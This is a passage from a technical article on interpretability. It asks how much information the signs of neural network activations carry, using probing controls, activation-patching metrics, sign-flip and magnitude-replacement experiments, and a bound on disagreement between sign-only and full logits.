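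This control concerns single coordinates, but a probe that combines many of them can succeed even on an untrained network, because random layers still pass on information about the input. Wilam's probes on raw activations were right 65% of the time on the residual stream of an untrained model and 80% of the time on its hidden units, while the same probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. A toxicity score of 0.92 might therefore partly reflect the words in the prompt, and the coordinates with the highest weights in Mistral's sign count do correspond to a group of swear words.

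Control tasks address the related problem that a probe may learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure, which gives each distinct word a random label and uses that label throughout the dataset, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

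A probe can memorise labels for sign patterns. With 2,560 weights and a bias, it can fit any labels on 2,561 affinely independent patterns. Reducing activations to signs could also lower accuracy on both the real and control tasks. If real accuracy fell from 97% to 94% and control accuracy from 90% to 75%, selectivity would rise from 7 to 19 points even though the probe did worse on the real task. Interpreting a change in selectivity therefore requires both accuracies.

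A control task with random labels does not always isolate what the probe itself learns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective method compared. The paper attributes the control score partly to the activations, which encode each word's identity. Sign patterns also identify individual tokens well, so control tasks have the same limitation for probes trained on signs.

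A more precise control shuffles labels only among inputs that share the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control probes learned from labels shuffled within each position, and the real probes' AUC averaged 0.28 higher on one model and 0.26 higher on the other. For toxicity, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among prompts that contain the same swear words.

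### Properties that come in amounts

Most of these experiments predict categories, which are the easiest case for signs. Predicting an amount, such as how toxic a prompt is, should depend more on magnitudes, and how much more depends on how the amount is spread over the coordinates. The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the amount's variance that they explain. The table gives the best R² a linear probe can reach in some simple Gaussian cases.

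| Where the amount appears | R² from raw values | R² from signs |
|---|---|---|
| In one coordinate | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| As a weighted sum of 2,560 independent coordinates | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| In 2,560 identical coordinates | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| In 2,560 coordinates, each with its own noise | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that the noise in each coordinate varies as much as the amount itself. Noise helps because without it the coordinates would be identical, and their signs would show only whether the amount is positive. With independent noise, a larger amount makes more of the coordinates positive, so the amount can be estimated from the number of positive signs. With thousands of coordinates, this estimate can be quite accurate, even though each sign discards the size of its coordinate.

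No published work appears to compare how well linear probes predict amounts from raw activations and from their signs, and Göring and colleagues leave such regression tasks to future work. The concept results of Nalagatla and colleagues provide limited, indirect evidence. In Qwen 3.5-4B, physics and countries were among the concepts with the strongest individual coordinates. Sadness was among those with the weakest, which the group attributes to sadness being a matter of degree. But fine-grained categories such as birds also had weak coordinates, so degree is not the only explanation.

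Milder compression can also affect retrieval more than classification. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tested models with 8-bit weights and activations, which keep far more information than signs alone. Compression changed the top answer in 6% to 7% of classification cases and the top search result in 52% to 53% of retrieval cases. Finding the closest of many similar items depends on small differences in score, but assigning a category label usually does not.

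A probe that predicts amounts also needs a control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the measure 1 − E/C, where E is the probe's error and C is its average error when the target values are randomly shuffled. If the error is 30 km and the shuffled error is 100 km, the score is 0.7. Comparing the scores for raw activations and for their signs would show how much of the improvement over shuffled data remains after the reduction.

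### What a probe detects and what the network uses

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between the direction that best separates two classes by a property and the direction along which a vector must move for the model to treat that property as reversed. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a shared background, these directions differ because the best probe has weights 1 and −1, while the property changes only the first coordinate. Moving a vector along the probe's direction would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property.

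*Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, a thesis on image models, reduces activations to signs by recording only whether each ReLU unit is active, which compresses the data about 60 times. Its method, Quant-CAM, uses these bits to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a classification. On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM outperformed an established method, Score-CAM, by 8% in deletion AUC and 2% in insertion AUC. These metrics track the classifier's output as parts of the image are removed or restored, and are unrelated to the AUC of a probe. The result suggests that signs can help locate important image regions, but the network itself still ran on its full activations.

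High detection scores do not guarantee that the signs affect the output. In Qwen3-32B, Nalagatla and colleagues detected concepts from the signs three quarters of the way through the model, but flipping those signs did not lower the scores of the related output tokens.

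## Loss, KL divergence and top-k agreement after patching one layer

A probe shows whether a property can be decoded from the signs. Measuring how much the network itself loses requires replacing the original vector with its sign-only copy and running the rest of the network.

### The procedure

For a language model, the test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text, and record the activation vector at the chosen layer and the logits at each position.
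2. Build the sign-only copy, with a stated zero point and scale factor.
3. Run the model on the same text again, and overwrite the vector with the copy when the computation reaches that layer.
4. Let the later layers run as usual.
5. Compare the two sets of logits, and average the result over many positions and texts.

The researcher also has to choose which positions to overwrite. If only one position changes, later layers can still recover some of the missing information from other positions through attention. The choice of layer matters because later layers can amplify or repair an error introduced early in the network, but no layers remain to do this after the last one.

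### Four ways to compare the outputs

Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q the patched model's. If the token that actually follows in the text is t, the original model's cross-entropy loss is −ln p(t), and the added loss is

ln p(t) − ln q(t).

Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so an added loss of 0.69 nats doubles it. KL divergence uses the whole distribution, not only the correct token:

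KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

If real text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the average added loss would equal the KL divergence. Top-k agreement ignores the probabilities and checks only whether the original model's first choice is among the patched model's k highest-scoring tokens. These examples use a vocabulary of three tokens, of which the first is correct:

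| Original probabilities | Patched probabilities | Added loss | KL divergence | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | −0.26 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | No |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 | No |

In the second row, a negligible change switches the top token in a near tie, which counts as a complete failure of top-1 agreement. In the third, the loss is unchanged because the correct token keeps its probability, although the other two tokens have swapped places. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against relying on discrete metrics such as top-k agreement. It recommends including at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in the logits, such as the log-probability of the answer.

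Loss recovered puts the added loss on a scale set by an ablation, which replaces the vector with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average over many inputs:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_patched) / (L_ablated − L_original).

If the original loss is 3.0 nats, the patched loss is 3.5 and the loss after replacing the vector with zeros is 8.0, the copy recovers 90%. If replacing the vector with its average instead gives a loss of 5.0, the same copy recovers 75%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used.

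KL divergence also needs careful arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with compressed versions of itself. 16-bit arithmetic rounded about 38% of the probabilities to zero, and one standard routine then returned an infinite KL for almost every token. Computing the KL directly from the logits gave the right value on every token. Such errors can also affect which layers are compressed. When KL scores were used to choose eight layers to leave uncompressed, errors in one routine led to four wrong choices and raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%.

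KL and squared error largely agree when compression is mild. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) reports how well each predicts the rise in perplexity when a single layer is reduced to 8-bit precision. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.79 for KL and 0.76 for the signal-to-noise ratio, the inverse of relative squared error. This means KL put about 90% of pairs of layers in the right order, and the signal-to-noise ratio about 88%. Errors at 8 bits are tiny compared with those of a sign-only copy, so the two metrics could disagree much more for signs.

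### What the scale factor changes

The first row of the table comes from doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The ranking stays the same, so top-k agreement is perfect for every k, but the KL divergence is 0.16 nats. Halving the logits again would reduce it to zero. When a sign-only copy is placed directly before the output head, its scale factor also multiplies every logit, so a poorly chosen scale can add KL divergence without changing the ranking. An analyst can separate this loss from the rest by fitting the scale factor on other text and reporting the KL that remains.

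If the copy is inserted immediately before the model's final RMSNorm, the normalisation removes the scale factor, so neither metric depends on it. Both metrics can depend on the scale factor if the copy is inserted at an earlier layer of the residual stream. Suppose the original vector has a root-mean-square magnitude of 10 and the next block adds an update with a magnitude of about 1. Because the block normalises its input, its update to a ±1 copy is still likely to have a magnitude of about 1, which is as large as the copy itself. The copy then makes up a much smaller share of the sum passed to the later layers than the original vector did, which can change the ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities.

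### Signs at the final layer

Nalagatla and colleagues tested the simplest case by taking the final hidden state for 200 prompts per model, setting every magnitude to 1, and multiplying the result by the output head. Their "accuracy" score measures agreement with the full model, which scores 100% by definition. The last two columns show the results of keeping only the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes, again reduced to signs.

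| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-100 | Top-1, largest 800 | Top-5, largest 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 96% | 64% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 96% | 48.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 96.5% | 50.5% | 75.5% |

The signs narrow the choice of token considerably. The vocabularies contain between about 32,000 and 262,000 tokens, and the model's top token almost always stayed in the top 100. But even on Mistral, the best of the four, the copy changed the top token on 35% of prompts. If each token of a generated text had an independent 65% chance of staying the same, ten in a row would stay the same only 1.3% of the time. Mistral also has the smallest vocabulary, so each token has fewer alternatives.

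As a control, the group shuffled the signs at random across the coordinates. Agreement fell to 0% on every model at top-1, top-5 and top-10. At top-100 it was 0% on three models and 0.5% (one prompt) on Qwen3-32B. A ±1 vector with the right number of positive entries therefore gives almost no agreement unless the signs are on the right coordinates.

It may seem odd that discarding most of the signs helped. Part of the explanation is geometric. A small coordinate contributes little to the original vector, but in the copy it counts as much as a large one. Dropping small coordinates removes this distortion, at the cost of losing what they did contribute. For 2,560 Gaussian coordinates, the 800 largest are those more than about 1.01 standard deviations from zero. They hold 60% of the total magnitude, and the cosine between the original vector and the reduced copy works out as

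0.479 / √(800/2,560) = 0.86,

where 0.479 is the average contribution per coordinate to the sum of the selected magnitudes, in standard deviations. With all 2,560 signs the cosine is 0.80, so the relative squared error at the best scale factor falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

Only Gemma 3-4B and Qwen 3.5-4B have 2,560 coordinates, however. In the wider models, 800 is a smaller share of the total, and the Gaussian calculation predicts a lower cosine:

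| Number of coordinates | Gaussian, all signs | Gaussian, largest 800 | Laplace, all signs | Laplace, largest 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 4,096 (Mistral 7B) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5,120 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Qwen3-32B gained the most in top-1 agreement, 14 points, where the Gaussian calculation predicts the largest drop in cosine. This conflict would be resolved if the coordinates had heavier tails than a Gaussian, as in a Laplace distribution, or if small coordinates mostly added noise to the logits. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

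In either case, the improvement doesn't come from the signs alone, because selecting the largest coordinates requires their magnitudes. If the coordinates are selected separately for each vector, recording which 800 of the 2,560 were chosen takes about 2,290 bits. Adding the 800 signs brings the total to about 3,090 bits, compared with 2,560 for the complete sign pattern.

### Restoring clean signs in a corrupted run

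A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, by damaging the input and then restoring part of the original activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls this denoising and explains that it tests whether the restored part is sufficient for the behaviour. Damaging part of a good run tests whether that part is necessary.

Nalagatla and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then restored the clean signs at the subject's position in one layer but kept the corrupted magnitudes. The table gives the median share of the lost probability that this recovered. The last column gives the same measure for random signs at each model's best early layer.

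| Model | 5% of depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −2.00 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| RWKV-4-3B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
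| Pythia-1.4B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

In early layers, the right signs restore nearly all of the answer's probability, even with magnitudes from a different input. This is a severe test because, if the two inputs have independent Gaussian magnitudes, the restored vector has a cosine of only 2/π, or 0.64, with the clean one, compared with 0.80 for a sign-only copy. The 0.64 would be higher if both inputs shared large coordinates. By the later layers, the model has copied the answer to other positions, as the group notes, so restoring the subject's position recovers less of the probability, and this decline doesn't mean that signs stop mattering there.

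Measuring recovery by the probability of the correct answer can make it look more complete than it is, because probability changes little near 1 even when the logits change a lot. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and the correct one leads by 6 logits in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 4 after restoration. Restoration has then recovered 75% of the lost logit difference but 98% of the lost probability.

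The random-sign column also depends on how strong the corruption was. A score of −2.00 means that the answer lost twice as much additional probability as the corruption had already removed. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the corruption must have removed at most a third of the answer's original probability on about half of Mistral's prompts. The control still shows that arbitrary signs don't help. It would also be useful to run the reverse test, restoring the clean magnitudes and leaving the corrupted signs in place.

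### The same signs at layers 48 and 60

The same group's work on concepts provides the strongest evidence that a readable sign pattern can be irrelevant to the output. Nalagatla and colleagues took the coordinates whose signs indicate a concept such as animals and flipped those signs away from the expected pattern at every position, keeping the magnitudes the same. They then measured the average change in the logits of the concept's tokens.

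In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, concepts were about equally detectable at layers 48 and 60, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90. Flipping the signs at layer 60 lowered the target logits of four out of five concepts by 5 to 9, but flipping them at layer 48 had no such effect. Patching therefore reveals a difference between the layers that a probe or a sign detector would miss.

The group attributes this to later layers deriving the concept again from earlier context. But they flipped the signs at every position, so layers after 48 had no intact copy of those coordinates to read. Any repair must have used other coordinates or the magnitudes. Alternatively, the later layers may make little use of the flipped coordinates. Relative depth alone doesn't explain the result, since flips three quarters of the way through Mistral 7B and Qwen 3.5-4B did change the logits. But those models have 8 layers left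 at that point, while Qwen3-32B has 16.

Across the four models, the flips lowered logits by about 5 to 24 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and concept. Lowering a logit by 5 divides the token's odds by about 150. The effect appeared only when more than about 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped.

In one control, forcing the coordinates towards their expected signs changed the logits by less than 3 in either direction, probably because most already had those signs. In another, flipping an equal number of random coordinates had a smaller effect than flipping the concept's own coordinates. This random-flip effect is approximately zero in the group's summary, but it was not always negligible. In the detailed results for countries in Mistral 7B, the drop was 3.9 for random flips and 6.2 for the concept's own coordinates.

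### Reversing negative signs

Flipping the signs of a small number of well-chosen neuron outputs can greatly increase a language model's loss. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied feedforward neurons in transformers that use smooth activation functions. In every layer, they selected the 2% of neurons whose values before the activation function were furthest from a Gaussian distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance. They made each negative output of these neurons positive and kept its magnitude. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, an added loss of 5.9 nats.

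The reversed values were small: the activation function, SiLU, never outputs less than about −0.28, so the reversal changes its output by at most 0.56. But that output then multiplies a second number, so changing the output's sign reverses the neuron's whole contribution.

Setting the negative values to zero did much less harm than reversing them. When Kong and colleagues zeroed them in 2% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, perplexity doubled, which is an added loss of about 0.7 nats. Reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it, so the squared error is four times as large. If the added loss had grown in proportion to the squared error, reversal would have added about 2.8 nats instead of 5.9. The excess suggests that a wrong sign does more harm than the size of the error alone would predict.

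This is not a test of sign-only copies, which keep the signs and discard the magnitudes. It also covers every layer at once and a group of neurons chosen for their sensitivity. Another result from the same work suggests that discarding magnitudes would also lose information in these neurons. In eight of the ten pairs of similar inputs that one Pythia 1.4B neuron separated most strongly, both values were negative and differed only in size. A sign-only copy would give both inputs in each of those pairs the same value.

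### Random changes of the same size

If patching in a sign-only copy of a layer's activations adds 0.5 nats of loss, the magnitudes may have carried important information, or any change that large to the activations may do similar damage. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to measure the added loss from a random change of the same length as the one the sign-only copy makes.

Shuffled signs don't provide that comparison, because they are much further from the original. The table shows several alternatives for a long vector of Gaussian coordinates, with the sign-only copy scaled to the original's length:

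| Replacement vector | Cosine with the original | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-only copy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled signs | 0 | 2 |
| Original plus random noise | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Original turned 37 degrees in a random direction | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Original with a random 10% of signs flipped | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Adding random noise to the original can match the sign-only copy's squared error but not its cosine, because the noise also makes the vector longer. Rotating the original by 37 degrees matches both, as does flipping a random tenth of its signs while keeping every magnitude. This last row is especially useful because patching can show whether losing all the magnitudes harms the network's output more than getting a tenth of the signs wrong.

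Research on sparse autoencoders shows that comparisons with a random perturbation depend heavily on how the random direction is chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which replacing an activation vector with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction errors therefore seemed unusually harmful.

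Using about 2 million tokens and the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the difference for random directions that were all equally likely. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so many random directions are ones the model rarely uses. They therefore also tried directions given by the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and by the difference between two real activations. With these controls, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same.

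*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) summarises the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears with a better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim were more cautious and reported considerable variation between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. So even if a sign-only copy does more harm than uniformly random noise, it might do no more harm than a realistic change of the same size.

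Lee and Heimersheim identified a second problem that applies directly to sign-only copies. Changes that subtract part of the original vector had a larger effect than those that didn't. The least-error copy subtracts part of the original because it shrinks the vector and adds a perpendicular remainder. A fair control should shrink the vector by the same amount and randomise only the remainder.

An error of the right size can also do unusual harm because of how it is arranged. For small errors, a common approximation puts the added loss at

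ΣFⱼεⱼ²,

where εⱼ is the error in coordinate j and Fⱼ is the mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to that coordinate. Signs and correlations between errors do not appear in the formula, so random noise with the same power in each coordinate should do the same damage.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested this prediction by reducing the precision of the residual stream at one block, mainly to 4 bits. They compared the resulting rounding error with Gaussian noise of equal power and with the same error after random sign changes. The models kept far more of their ability to use information from the context under both controls. The rounding error did more damage because rounding set many small coordinates to zero together, which deleted part of the signal.

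A sign-only copy enlarges small coordinates instead of deleting them as 4-bit rounding does. The 4-bit result therefore doesn't predict whether signs would do better or worse than noise, but it does show that comparing the two is worthwhile.

Average loss can understate how much factual knowledge a model has lost. In the same work, Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models with 4-bit inputs to every linear layer. Perplexity ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the same order as the drop in accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from memory. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23% in relative terms. Each model lost facts that only it knew six to eight times as often as facts that all four knew. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on rare facts, so losing those facts barely changes the average loss.

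No one appears to have published a KL figure for patching sign-only activations into a language model, with or without a control of equal size. Nalagatla and colleagues report only top-k agreement for their final-layer test, and their sign restoration keeps magnitudes from another input. Göring and colleagues replaced magnitudes inside running networks, but in image classifiers and at every layer at once.

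### Training with binary codes

A learned binary code might do better than a sign-only copy, since the network never learned to express its activations in signs. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by training sparse autoencoders whose features could only be on or off. For each input, an encoder sets the k strongest features to 1, and a decoder adds up their learned directions. The code records which features are present but not how strong they are. Its entries are 0 or 1 and refer to learned features, so it isn't a sign pattern of the network's own coordinates.

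Quirke and colleagues trained binary sparse coders, which discard activation strengths. These coders still left more of the variance in the model's activations unexplained than ordinary sparse coders did, and they increased cross-entropy loss more when patched into the model. The researchers do not recommend them for most purposes.

The binary code also moved some of the missing information into features that were active very often and had no clear meaning. Some were active on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary coder used for comparison was active on more than 10%. The researchers had hoped to eliminate features that are meaningful only when strongly active, and the binary features were easier to interpret by a simple average. Weighting features by how often they were active removed this advantage on a model with 135 million parameters, although it remained in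 a single training run on a model with 1.7 billion.

Classification gave a different result from patching. Quirke and colleagues also trained transcoders, which predict the output of a feedforward block from its input, and fine-tuned them to reduce the KL divergence of the patched model. Simple classifiers that used a few features to recognise concepts scored higher with the binary transcoders than with the ordinary ones at three of the four layers tested, for example 67.8% against 60.4% at layer 9.

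## Replacing magnitudes in every layer, and the logit margin

Göring and colleagues corrupted every hidden layer of an image classifier at once, flipping signs in one experiment and replacing magnitudes in another. Flipping signs reduced accuracy much more, although the two changes are about equally large by cosine similarity. The group also derived a condition under which the signs in the last hidden layer determine the network's answer.

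### Two ways to corrupt a network

In both experiments, Göring and colleagues selected each neuron in every hidden layer at random with the same probability. In the first, they reversed the sign of each selected neuron's output and kept its magnitude. The next layer computed its values from the corrupted outputs, so errors could spread and combine with that layer's own flips.

In the second experiment, they first ran the network normally and stored the sign of every neuron. They then ran it again on the same image, replacing the magnitude of each selected neuron with the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. They imposed the stored signs at every later layer, so only magnitudes could differ from the normal run. When they selected all neurons, every neuron in the network had a random magnitude but kept its sign from the normal run.

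They tested feedforward networks on SVHN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with five random selections of neurons per setting.

| Network | Activation function | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | ReLU | About chance | Loses about 36 points |
| Feedforward | GELU | About chance | Loses about 34 points |
| Feedforward | SiLU | About chance | Loses about 32 points |
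| Feedforward | tanh | About chance | Loses about 2 points (80% to 78%) |
| ResNet-18 | All four | About chance | Keeps 93–95% accuracy |

Chance is about 10%. The main text places the collapse at 20% of signs flipped, while an appendix reports that 10% is already enough.

### Nearly equal cosines

Suppose a layer's coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance. Flipping a random 20% of the signs leaves the vector's length unchanged. The flipped coordinates hold 20% of the squared length on average, and their contribution to the inner product with the original vector becomes negative, so the average cosine is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

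Replacing the magnitudes leaves a cosine of √(2/π) × √(2/π) = 2/π, or 0.64. Clean signs combined with independent Gaussian magnitudes from another input give the same cosine.

| Change to one layer | Cosine with original | Relative squared error at best scale | Hamming similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of signs flipped | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 20% of signs flipped | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| All magnitudes replaced | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1 |

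By cosine or squared error, flipping 20% of the signs is only slightly worse than replacing every magnitude. If the appendix is right about flipping 10% of the signs, that change does more harm than replacing every magnitude even though it has a higher cosine.

The 0.60 holds for any distribution of magnitudes, as long as the flips are independent of them. The 0.64 is specific to Gaussian coordinates and can be lower in a real layer, with ReLU an extreme case. If Göring and colleagues applied their rule for zeros literally, neurons that output zero were given random negative values, and the cosine for a rectified Gaussian is only 0.45. The ReLU networks still stayed well above chance.

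### The objection about forced signs

The two experiments are not matched, because Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs after replacing magnitudes but restored nothing after flipping signs. A simple model shows how much this could matter. It has very wide layers with random weights, Gaussian coordinates and no activation function. Each layer preserves the cosine between a clean vector and its corrupted version, and each new corruption multiplies that cosine by 0.60 or 0.64.

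| Layers corrupted | Signs flipped (20%) | Magnitudes replaced, signs not restored | Magnitudes replaced, signs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

If the signs were not restored, the two corruptions would do almost the same damage in this model. Random magnitudes in the first layer alone would give 28% of the second layer's neurons the wrong sign. A trained network may suppress such errors better than random weights do, but by this calculation, restoring the signs could account for most of the difference in accuracy.

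The repair also makes the second experiment less demanding than it sounds, because the accuracy would be the same if only the last hidden layer had random magnitudes. In a feedforward network, the output layer takes input only from the last hidden layer. When every magnitude is replaced, that layer consists of stored signs and new random magnitudes, so nothing from the corrupted earlier layers reaches the output.

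A matched test would flip signs in the last hidden layer alone. Flipping 20% of them would multiply each logit, apart from its constant term, by 0.60 on average. The random error shrinks relative to that average as the layer gets wider, so a wide network might keep most of its accuracy. Göring and colleagues do not appear to report this test.

They defend the asymmetry as deliberate. If corrupted magnitudes could spread freely, they would flip signs in later layers, and the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of magnitudes. Flipping a sign leaves the activation's magnitude unchanged, so in their view the first experiment needs no repair. They say the second experiment tests what remains of the computation when the signs are held fixed, not whether the network could recover those signs by itself.

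This is a good defence of the narrow claim that exact magnitudes add little once all the signs are known, but it doesn't show that networks tolerate errors in magnitudes better than errors in signs. The argument that sign flips need no repair also holds only within the layer where they occur, because a flipped sign changes both the signs and the magnitudes in later layers.

### Earlier tests with on/off patterns

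In an older experiment without the repair, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, replaced every positive ReLU output in one layer with the same constant, left the zeros alone, and ran the rest of the network without retraining. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they did this at the last convolutional layer, but it was lower at intermediate layers. VGG16, a much deeper network trained on the large ImageNet dataset, also did well at the last layer, but its accuracy fluctuated across earlier layers.

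This is consistent with the objection. The on/off pattern is almost enough near the output, but losing the magnitudes in the middle of the network can cause errors that later layers do not correct.

Retraining gives a more favourable result. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) used the on/off pattern of a trained ReLU network to gate a second network of the same shape. Each neuron in the second network output its weighted sum if the corresponding neuron in the first was active, and zero otherwise. They froze the gates and trained the second network's weights from scratch. It reached 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary ReLU network and 67.1% with gates from an untrained network.

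The second network still received the image, so it could use information that the gates lacked. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) replaced this input with the constant 1 in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, so the second network received information about the image only through the gates. Accuracy did not fall noticeably. However, they trained both networks together in this arrangement. The on/off patterns of all layers can therefore contain enough information to classify an image, but an ordinary network may still rely on magnitudes that it could have learned to do without.

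### Why the activation function and architecture matter

Göring and colleagues attribute the losses in feedforward networks to the symmetry of the activation function φ. φ is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign with its input, and an even part, [φ(z) + φ(−z)]/2, which is the same for z and −z. The sign of z therefore carries no information about the even part. At z = 1, the even part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh. Ranking the functions by loss in accuracy gives the same order.

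The sizes of the increases fit less well. Going from tanh to SiLU raises the even part by 0.23 and the loss by 30 points, while going from SiLU to ReLU raises the even part by 0.27 but the loss by only 4 points.

The random magnitudes also have the wrong scale for some activation functions. They average 0.80 for both signs. This suits tanh but is far too large for SiLU's negative outputs, which never go below about −0.28. The losses of 32 to 36 points therefore combine the effects of discarding magnitudes and using the wrong scale. Drawing each replacement from the neuron's own magnitudes for that sign would separate the two effects, and would probably cause smaller losses.

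The group attributes ResNet-18's robustness to its skip connections, which add each block's input to its output and so help preserve the signs. Another possible reason is that ResNet-18 averages each channel over the positions of its final feature map, usually 16 for images of this size. The random magnitudes have a standard deviation of 0.60, but the average of 16 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so averaging removes much of the noise before the output layer. The two architectures were also tested on different datasets, which makes the cause harder to identify.

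### Splitting a logit into two parts

A logit is a weighted sum over the last hidden layer, and it divides exactly into a part that depends only on the signs and a remainder. Let neuron j have sign sⱼ and magnitude mⱼ, and let w_cj be its weight for class c. The logit is

f_c = Σ w_cj sⱼ mⱼ + b_c,

where b_c is a constant. Göring and colleagues replace each magnitude with its sign-conditional mean μⱼ(sⱼ), the average magnitude of that neuron when it has that sign. This gives

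f_c = [Σ w_cj sⱼ μⱼ(sⱼ) + b_c] + Σ w_cj sⱼ (mⱼ − μⱼ(sⱼ)).

The bracket is the sign-only logit, and the second sum is the residual. The network's answer depends on margins, which are differences between the logits of two classes. Subtracting one logit from another splits the margin in the same way:

full margin = sign-only margin T + residual R.

The two vectors from the earlier examples, a = (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = (1, −3, 2.5, −1.5), have the same signs, so replacing their magnitudes with sign-conditional means turns both into (2, −2, 1.5, −1). Suppose the weights of class 1 minus those of class 2 are (1, 2, 0, 0), and the two classes have equal constants.

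| Input | Full margin of class 1 over class 2 | Sign-only margin T | Residual R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| b | −5 | −2 | −3 |

The full network assigns a to class 1 and b to class 2. The sign-only version cannot distinguish them and assigns both to class 2. It misclassifies a because the residual, 3, is larger than the sign-only margin, 2, and in the opposite direction.

### A bound on disagreement

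Göring and colleagues use this split to limit how often the sign-only version disagrees with the full network. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the full network chooses class y and the sign-only version chooses class c. The full margin of y over c is then positive, but T is zero or negative. Since the full margin is T + R, the residual must be at least as large as T in absolute value.
2. Consider all inputs that have the same sign pattern and the same predicted class y. For these inputs T is a fixed number. Let r be the root-mean-square residual among them. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Applied to R², it gives a probability of at most r²/T² that the residual is as large as T.
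3. Any of the C − 1 other classes could be the one that wins, so the probabilities add up. Let Z be the smallest value of |T|/r among those classes. Each term is then at most 1/Z², and averaging over inputs gives

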